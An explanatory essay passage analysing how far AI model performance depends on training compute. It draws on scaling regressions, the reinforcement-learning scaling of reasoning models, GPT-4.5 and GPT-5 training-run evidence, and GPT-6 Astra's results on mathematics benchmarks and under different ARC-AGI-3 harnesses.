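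Using one team and one body of text probably helped a good deal. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites work in which pretraining loss tracked ability closely, even across different network designs, as long as the training text stayed the same. The relationship weakens when the text and the later training differ. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that models with similar training compute vary widely in reasoning and in following instructions. So a developer can forecast its own next model fairly well, but an outsider can't do the same for a rival's model from the size of its training run alone.

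### An early estimate across many developers

Several studies compare compute with test scores, rather than loss, across the whole field. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) collected 1,058 papers on recognising images, detecting objects, answering questions, translating, and finding names in text.

In theory, the error of a statistical estimate falls at best with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes four times the data. Neural networks work well when they have more parameters than data points, so the network has to grow with the data. Because training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of data points, halving the error takes at least 16 times the compute.

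In practice, halving the error rate took far more compute. In image recognition, the error rate was proportional to C^−0.11, where C is compute, so ten times the compute removed 22% of the errors and halving them took about 500 times the compute. In question answering, halving the errors took about 200 times the compute. For object detection and two language tasks, it would take around 10¹⁵ times as much hardware, so adding hardware was not a practical way to improve results on these tasks.

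Compute explained 43% of the variation in image recognition scores. A time trend, added to represent better methods, explained another 12%, and three years of better methods improved scores about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. The researchers warned that progress along these lines was quickly becoming unaffordable, but companies have kept paying for it.

### Compute and the scores of 809 models

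Neil Thompson, who also worked on the study of chess, weather and proteins, returned to the question with newer data. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and corrected them for guessing. They estimated each model's training compute as 6ND and fitted this regression:

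ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 · log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score y. The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer term captures what one company does better than others with the same compute, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The model term is whatever remains.

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.789, or 2.2. A model that scores 50%, with odds of 1 to 1, would reach odds of 2.2 to 1, or 69%. Another tenfold increase would take it to 83%, and a third to 91%. The gain in points shrinks as the score nears 100%. The estimated slope of 0.789 has a standard error of 0.19, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.2.

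The other terms are also large. Better shared methods reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods. Microsoft needed about a sixtieth as much compute as small developers to reach the same score. Even among models from the same company and period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

Mertens and his co-authors estimated each factor's contribution to the scores with a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors in every possible order and averages the results. This deals with the problem that arose with chess, where hardware's share depended on whether the hardware or the software changed first. Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores, developers for 14% and shared progress for about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Among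 major developers, compute's share was 45%.

The headline result is much higher. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) reports that 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier is "explained by scale alone". The two figures measure different things, so they do not contradict each other.

The 32% describes differences between models, and most of those models are small. About 770 of the entries on the main leaderboard are versions of 211 base models, which other people have often adapted for particular purposes. The compute estimate for each version uses its base model's amount of training text, so versions of the same model have the same estimated compute, which therefore cannot explain why one scores higher than another.

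The higher figure is the share of a single top model's score that the regression attributes to compute. That share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, a Meta model that led the sample in 2023, and 88% for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. These percentages depend on the amount of compute used as the starting point. Based on the published coefficients, both fit a starting point of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny amount by today's standards. Starting from 10²² FLOP would give about 52% for Llama 2 and 81% for GPT-4.5.

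Compute's contribution to the improvement from one model to the other is more useful for the middle claim, because it does not depend on the starting point. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 in log-odds. On these figures, compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole gain. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the companies added 0.3, while the model term subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its compute.

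### Testing the inputs

That conclusion depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI has not published. For models with unpublished compute, Mertens and his co-authors used figures from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. Training Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the reported rise of nearly 5,000-fold implies about 4 × 10²⁷ for GPT-4.5. Colossus, the leading machine of March 2025, would have needed about 19 months for that at 40% utilisation, and it belonged to another company. Epoch AI's estimates for the largest training runs of the period are around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP or lower.

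The slope is uncertain too. When the team looked only at the larger models from major developers, which are the ones that matter at the frontier, it fell from 0.789 to 0.467. Combining the two slopes with the published compute figure and with a tenth of it gives quite different answers:

| Slope | Training compute of GPT-4.5 | Compute's contribution to the gain of 2.5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.789 (all models) | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.9 | 115% |
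| 0.789 (all models) | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.1 | 84% |
| 0.467 (large models) | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.7 | 68% |
| 0.467 (large models) | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.3 | 50% |

The lowest figure is probably too low, because errors in the compute estimates flatten the slope, and correcting them might steepen it again. Still, it is safer to estimate between half and most of the gain than all of it.

Mertens and his co-authors repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai figures, and compute remained the largest contributor. The top model then becomes DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that scored 73.2%. The paper lists its training compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches the formula's result for 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and it uses 37 billion. Counting only those gives about 3.3 × 10^24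 FLOP, an eighteenth of the published figure and only four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. At the slope of 0.789, compute then accounts for about 0.5 of the 1.8 gain in log-odds, or roughly a quarter. DeepSeek also trained its model on about seven times as much text as Meta used for Llama 2 70B.

The formula has the opposite problem with some small models. Mertens and his co-authors report that the compute major developers needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, ending with Nvidia's Minitron 4B at 10^21.4 FLOP. For 4 billion parameters, that corresponds to about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left. The count covers only the retraining, so it omits much of the computation behind the model, as do the totals for weather models that learn from ECMWF's simulations.

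C is calculated from N and D, so a larger C means a larger model, more text or both. The slope of 0.789 therefore measures what developers gained by scaling up both together. A company that bought the chips but had no more good text would gain less, as the experiments with repeated text show.

Mertens and his co-authors also left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The 6ND formula doesn't count the compute these models use to answer questions or to make many attempts at problems during reinforcement learning. When the team included these models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

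## GPT-4.5 and the first reasoning models

Between September 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI released two models that used more compute in different ways. GPT-4.5 was a conventional language model, much larger than its predecessors. o1 belonged to a new line of reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service within five months, while reasoning became standard in its later models. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who supported a very large training run at Microsoft, concludes that AI no longer needs giant supercomputers.

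### The large model

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Leaked data described in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that the company trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At peak speed, those chips would have performed about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ implies that they ran at about a third of their peak. Microsoft then built a much bigger machine. Lockwood writes in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026) that Microsoft announced it in May 2024 as the cluster for training GPT-4's successor.

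GPT-4.5 followed on 27 February 2025. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), OpenAI attributed the improvement to more compute and data, along with changes to the network's design and the training process, so even this model does not show the effect of hardware alone. Fortune (2025) reported that outsiders guessed it had 4 or 5 trillion parameters. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists an input price of $2 for GPT-4.1 and o3, the two models OpenAI recommends instead.

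OpenAI published GPT-4.5's scores beside those of GPT-4o, its mainstream model at the time, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA, advanced science questions | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to existing software | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
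| SWE-Lancer Diamond, freelance programming jobs | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test in the table, but o3-mini solved more than twice as many of the mathematics problems as GPT-4.5 at a small fraction of its size. GPT-4.5 did far better than o3-mini on factual questions, probably because reasoning can't recover a fact that a model never learned. It also did better on the freelance jobs, which is harder to explain given o3-mini's lead on software repairs.

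OpenAI had warned on launch day that it might not keep such an expensive model in its API, which developers' programs use to access its models. On 14 April, it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 on 14 July. In *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user replied that GPT-4.1 was good enough for most applications but far behind GPT-4.5. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat (2025) that GPT-4.5 would remain available to individual ChatGPT users, so Lockwood's claim that the public could no longer use the model after the shutdown is wrong, or at least premature.

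### How a reasoning model uses compute

A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token it processes, roughly two operations per parameter. The inference compute for one answer is therefore approximately:

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

A model that has to answer immediately uses little more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. A developer can increase the computation by making the model larger, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, or by letting it write more tokens. A reasoning model uses the extra tokens to write a chain of thought before it answers, in which it can split the problem into steps, check them and try another approach.

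Models need training to use the extra length well, and OpenAI supplied it through reinforcement learning. The company has not published its full method, but Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical one. The model makes 16 attempts at the same mathematics problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In its simplest form, the training signal for an attempt, called its advantage, is:

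advantage = reward − average reward of the 16 attempts

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each successful attempt then has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed one has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only sometimes, and these problems have to get harder as the model improves.

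This kind of training also gets little information from each unit of compute. The model may write 12,000 tokens and learn only whether its answer was right or wrong, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction on every token.

On AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems with one attempt each, while GPT-4o solved about a tenth. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. Both gains came entirely from inference compute, since the trained model stayed the same.

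A programming contest gave a similar result. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. No human contestant could submit that many programs, so the higher score is better evidence of what compute can do than of how the model compares with people.

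### The price of each gain

OpenAI's announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, one against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute. Accuracy rose smoothly in both. The compute axes were logarithmic, as in Sam Altman's formula, and OpenAI had removed their numbers.

In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the charts' missing scales and concluded that each chart covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, extra inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while extra reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. A tenfold increase in compute therefore added about 30 points for inference but only 16 or 17 for reinforcement learning. At those rates, going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning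 compute.

Ord took a second estimate from a later OpenAI chart, which showed scores across o1 and o3 rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement-learning compute grew 10,000-fold, an average of 15.5 points per tenfold increase.

Even at that rate, reinforcement learning was a bargain at first because companies had spent so little on it. Suppose pretraining costs 1 unit. The effect of each further tenfold increase on the total bill then depends on where the developer starts:

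| Reinforcement-learning compute | Total training compute | Effect of the next tenfold increase on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 9.2 times |

Ord thinks OpenAI went from roughly the first row to the second between o1 and o3. He estimates that the gain matched what the older model would have achieved by writing three times as many tokens, which would have tripled the cost of every answer. He also notes that a launch chart from xAI suggested Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. Epoch AI argued that reinforcement-learning compute could grow tenfold every few months only while it was a small part of total training compute. After that, its growth would have to slow to match the total's, which was roughly fourfold a year.

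Ord's boldest estimate is that reinforcement-learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute. He first equates a 100-fold increase in training compute with a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute, citing Epoch AI and Jones's experiments on the board game Hex. He then doubles the number of tenfold increases from three to six, because reinforcement learning needs twice as many as inference.

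The first step is uncertain. Jones found that a tenfold increase in training could replace about a 15-fold increase in search, so a hundredfold increase in training would replace about a 225-fold increase in search. Using that figure lowers the final estimate from a millionfold to about 50,000-fold. Neither increase is feasible once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, but the gap between the two estimates shows that the exact number is unreliable.

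In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agreed with Ord that longer chains of thought account for much of the benefit, but considered his data thin. Better training methods could also steepen the slope, and answers that need a long chain of thought today may soon not need one. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold.

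### The ScaleRL experiments

Epoch AI based its point about better methods on the study by Khatri and colleagues, who did much of their work at Meta. The study is more useful than OpenAI's charts for judging reinforcement learning because it reports the compute on its axes and varies one design choice at a time.

The team mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 of them to measure progress. Individual experiments took up to 16,000 GPU-hours and the whole study more than 400,000. Khatri and colleagues fitted each run with a curve that levels off:

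R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that solve the held-back problems after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply R rises.

In one comparison, B was about 2 for ScaleRL, the team's best recipe. With that value, a run has made 20% of its total gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. Near the middle, the curve looks much like the straight lines in OpenAI's charts. Well past the middle, another tenfold increase in compute adds almost nothing.

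The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with the 8-billion-parameter model, extended it to 100,000 and then trained that long. The results stayed close to the prediction. A developer can therefore find out fairly early whether a recipe is worth scaling, which matters because some recipes that look better in short runs level off at lower performance.

Better training methods can raise the ceiling without more hardware. In one early version of the ScaleRL recipe, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer lifted the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the model use different software, so rounding errors lead them to assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training rule depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so the errors had been corrupting the training signal. The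 fix made little difference once the team had adopted the rest of the recipe, which suggests that several of their improvements addressed the same instability.

Other ways of raising the ceiling do take more compute. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but led to a higher final score. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. That comparison excludes the compute used to pretrain the larger model, but it supports Greg Brockman's claim that a better base model learns faster in the later stages of training.

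For a fixed model, method and set of problems, the study contradicts the strong claim because the gains from reinforcement learning level off. However, it covers mainly mathematics, and the held-back problems come from the same collection as the training problems. It was also small by commercial standards. The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, which a cluster of 100,000 chips supplies in one hour.

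### Lockwood's case against giant clusters

Lockwood presented his argument in a ten-minute slot at a supercomputing conference and published it in May 2026. He had designed AI training systems at Microsoft and spent a year there supporting the training of a massive model. He now works for VAST, which sells storage for AI systems and so has an interest in what customers build next. He describes his account as partly fact, partly extrapolation and partly opinion, but does not label which parts are which.

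His account draws most directly on his own experience when he describes the work. The newest chips arrive in large numbers, along with new processors, network cards and packaging designs, before anyone has used them in production. Rare faults that escape testing all appear once training begins. Specialists have to watch the machine day and night, because idle chips cost as much as working ones. A run can also seem to progress normally for weeks, then go wrong and leave the developer with a useless model.

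Lockwood infers how many GPUs GPT-4.5 ran on from its price per token, which was 15 times that of GPT-4o. He assumes that OpenAI earned similar margins on both models and that GPT-4o ran on one server with eight GPUs, which gives about 120 GPUs for each copy of GPT-4.5. OpenAI confirmed that the model needed a lot of compute, but it may also have set a high price to limit demand while chips were scarce.

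The claim that o1 came from a smaller, older supercomputer is also an inference, and a weaker one. Lockwood points out that OpenAI released o1 and GPT-4.5 too close together to have trained both on one machine, that Microsoft announced no second giant cluster, and that OpenAI never described o1's training as an ordeal. This evidence fits his conclusion but doesn't establish which machine OpenAI used. The claim also covers only o1's reasoning training, which may have taken little compute compared with training the underlying model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on a base model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and it estimates that training GPT-4o took very roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than GPT-4.

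Lockwood attributes the continued construction of giant clusters mostly to sunk costs. Microsoft bought the land for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2023, when GPT-4 had just made larger models look like a safe investment, and expected to finish the site in 2026. Sunk costs are a plausible explanation for Fairwater, but not for new orders. By the autumn of 2025, months after the disappointment with GPT-4.5, OpenAI was signing deals that could take its spending past $1 trillion. Much of the computing capacity from these deals will serve users, so they don't show that OpenAI needs one enormous training machine.

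He does think large clusters are useful for finishing the same run sooner. In data from about two dozen commercial training runs, he found that developers chose to train medium-sized models for hours or days. A short run needs fewer night shifts, and a failure wastes less time. If this pattern is general, a cluster's size is an even weaker indicator of the size of the models trained on it than the tenfold gap between machines and runs suggested.

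### How large a step GPT-4.5 was

Lockwood's conclusion that the scaling laws failed depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, and OpenAI has not published the figure. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI notes that each whole-number step in the GPT series had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. A half step would suggest that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much as GPT-4.

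Epoch AI's own database gives a much smaller step, a threefold increase from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 to 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5. But Epoch estimated the GPT-4.5 figure from the model's benchmark scores. That method assigns a low compute figure to any model with low scores, so it cannot show whether a model did badly for its compute. The unofficial GPT-4.5 figure that Mertens and his co-authors used, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would make the step almost 200-fold.

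If the step in compute was about tenfold, GPT-4.5 improved about as much as expected from earlier models. Corrected for guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, its odds of a right answer were 2.6 times those of GPT-4o. In the regression on 809 models, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds on a different but comparable test by 2.2. The regression found that GPT-4.5 scored lower than its compute would predict, but most of that shortfall disappears if the true compute was a tenth of the unofficial figure. The comparison with GPT-4o is only a rough check, because GPT-4o also used newer methods than GPT-4.

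The comparison with the reasoning models is also uneven. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4.5 received much the same training after pretraining as GPT-4o, using example answers and human ratings. It had no reasoning training. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives some idea of how much a larger pretraining run helps, and comparing o1 with GPT-4o does the same for reasoning training. Comparing GPT-4.5 with o1 mixes the two effects, and OpenAI never released a version of GPT-4.5 with reasoning training that would have separated them.

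### The smaller run behind GPT-5

GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship, is the best evidence for Lockwood's view. It was released in August 2025 and very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet OpenAI reported that it scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, almost twice GPT-4.5's 38.0%.

Epoch AI explained the smaller run by the savings that new reasoning methods offered at the time. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which covers all the later stages. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could give similar performance. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving in pretraining a rough estimate that varies by benchmark.

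A company with such methods could also have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't have enough time, experimental compute or problems to train on to do this before competitors overtook it. The final training run also uses only part of the compute needed to develop a model. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the company probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

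Chips were also scarce. Transformer quotes an estimate by Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, such a run would take about 320,000 H100s. OpenAI also needed many of its chips to serve users and run experiments. Bob McGrew, the company's former head of research, wrote that pretraining was on hold until the returns on reasoning fell to the level of the returns on pretraining.

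Epoch AI therefore described the move to a smaller run as temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that a shortage of good text or suitable problems might prove this prediction wrong. GPT-6 Astra provides a later test of it.

### Ideas as the constraint

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, thinks research ideas have become scarcer than compute. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, which companies liked because adding compute and data to a known recipe was a low-risk investment. Now, he said, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

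His main evidence is how little hardware some important ideas needed. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, trained on two GPUs. The experiments in the original transformer paper each used at most 64 GPUs from 2017, which he compared to about two current ones. He added that o1's reasoning had arguably not been "the most compute-heavy thing in the world".

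Patel objected that the transformer convinced people only after researchers had tested it at increasing scales, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever also granted that much more compute helps a company build the best system, particularly when its rivals use the same methods. His own company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, far less than OpenAI spends, so he has reason to hope that ideas matter more than chips. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that current scaling would keep producing improvements but that something important would still be missing.

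The o1 case fits both halves of his view. OpenAI needed an idea to make long chains of thought useful, and that idea then gave it a new way to turn compute into correct answers. GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o and scored 27 points higher on AIME. At Ord's slope of 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, using 15 times the inference compute on a model that already reasons would add about 35 points (30 × log₁₀ 15), without a giant pretraining run. The slope holds only in the middle of the scale, and price is an imperfect stand-in for compute, but spending more on inference for a reasoning model was clearly the better choice for mathematics in 2025. GPT-4.5 was better at factual recall, answering 62.5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, against o1's 47%.

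GPT-4.5 is therefore better evidence that the best use of compute had changed than that scaling had failed. The larger pretraining run improved the model, probably by about as much as expected from the trend, but OpenAI had found something that took less compute to scale. That weakens the middle claim for this period, because the largest gains in mathematics and programming came from a new training method, and adding hardware became valuable again only after that method existed.

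## GPT-6 Astra and Grok: models from the largest clusters

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about a year after GPT-5. Epoch AI had expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI did return to larger training runs. xAI (now SpaceXAI), which develops the Grok models, had invested in very large machines almost from the start. If cluster size decides which models solve the hardest problems, these two developers' models should do especially well on them.

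### The training run behind Astra

OpenAI described Astra's training run as its largest ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The data-centre builder Crusoe built the site, a campus in Abilene. Greg Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the run was OpenAI's first on more than 100,000 GPUs.

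Some press reports overstated the machine's size by a factor of 72 because they counted racks instead of GPUs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, and he named the NVLink72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) correctly refers to GPUs in its headline but to "server racks" in its text. A hundred thousand racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) explains that Huang almost certainly meant 100,000 GPUs, which fill about 1,400 racks. The 400,000 GPUs he promised were "coming online next", so they were not used to train Astra.

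The 100,000 figure is a threshold, so we cannot tell from it how much larger this run was than the previous one. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, also trained at Abilene on Nvidia's GB200 systems, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*. GPT-5.5 could have used anywhere from 30,000 to 90,000 GPUs, for example.

OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute, and Brockman declined to discuss the model's internal details. The LifeArchitect.ai page *GPT 6* reserves its parameter and data figures for paying clients and gives an unsourced guess that pretraining ran from about January to July 2026. The table below therefore gives a rough estimate of training compute, assuming 100,000 GPUs, each with a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation, which together deliver 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

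| Assumed length of run | Training compute (arithmetic) | Multiple of GPT-4's estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 19 |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 37 |
| 180 days | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 74 |

Training in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly double these totals, while poor utilisation during reinforcement learning would lower them. The middle figure is 12 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 but a fifth of the unofficial estimate. Epoch AI's forecast about GPT-6 was therefore probably right, though the size of the increase is highly uncertain.

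OpenAI's data disclosures do little to narrow the range. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, the top bracket on the form. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model with 2.5 trillion parameters on about 51 trillion tokens. But any run above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at that ratio would also fall into the top bracket.

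### Astra's results in mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the current version of Tier 4, compared with 83.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Scores of 97.6% and 87.8% match 40 and 36 correct answers out of 41, so Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 may have been only four problems.

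Even that lead is a little uncertain. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found that the figure for Fable 5.1 had dropped from 87.8% to 78% before settling at 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Astra also has almost no room left to improve on Tier 4, so the test cannot measure what a larger run would add.

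Unsolved problems are a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 of the 652 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, selected for their interest and difficulty. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Epoch AI (2026) lets a model try each problem only once and stops the attempt after $300 or 72 hours. At Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, $300 buys at most six million output tokens.

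Astra, one of the five AIs tested, solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. That is impressive for a system working alone on questions no one had answered, but far below the 97.6% on Tier 4. According to Epoch AI, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. A larger budget might well raise Astra's score, but the gain would come from inference compute or better use of the model, since the training run would be unchanged.

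OpenAI had already announced on 1 August that Astra, then unreleased, had made ten mathematical advances. Quanta Magazine reports that these included solutions to three Erdős problems. OpenAI added a result on prime numbers in the launch post. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186.

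These results are better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, because nobody could have trained on the answers. But they are worse evidence of how often Astra succeeds, because OpenAI chose the problems, whereas Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their set of problems in advance and counted every failure.

The ten advances also may not have needed the largest training run. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that the public version of Claude Fable reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noted that both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable had since proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Alpöge works for a competitor,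 and knowing which problems are within reach helps a great deal. Still, if smaller or older models could have solved some of these problems, part of Astra's achievement came from someone choosing the right questions to ask it.

The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, also cited by eWeek, praised the results but warned against generalising from them. Mathematics has right and wrong answers and an endless supply of practice problems, while cancer research has neither. Board games share both advantages with mathematics, which allowed AlphaZero to turn computing power into skill so directly.

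### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

Astra's most widely quoted score was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional games. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human testers. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, also tested Astra another way and got 62.7%.

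The difference comes from the harness, the software that surrounds a model while it works. The harness controls which tools the model can use, what it sees at each step and what it keeps in memory. In a game, the harness gives the model a description of the current screen, the model reasons and chooses an action, and the harness carries out that action. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two versions. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and passes on only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

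| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Every number in the table comes from the same trained model, so the size of the training cluster cannot explain the gap between the columns. More inference compute doesn't explain it either. On games that Astra solved under both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, and the best score cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard result. Astra did far better with its memory intact and no extended reasoning than with maximum reasoning and only its own notes.

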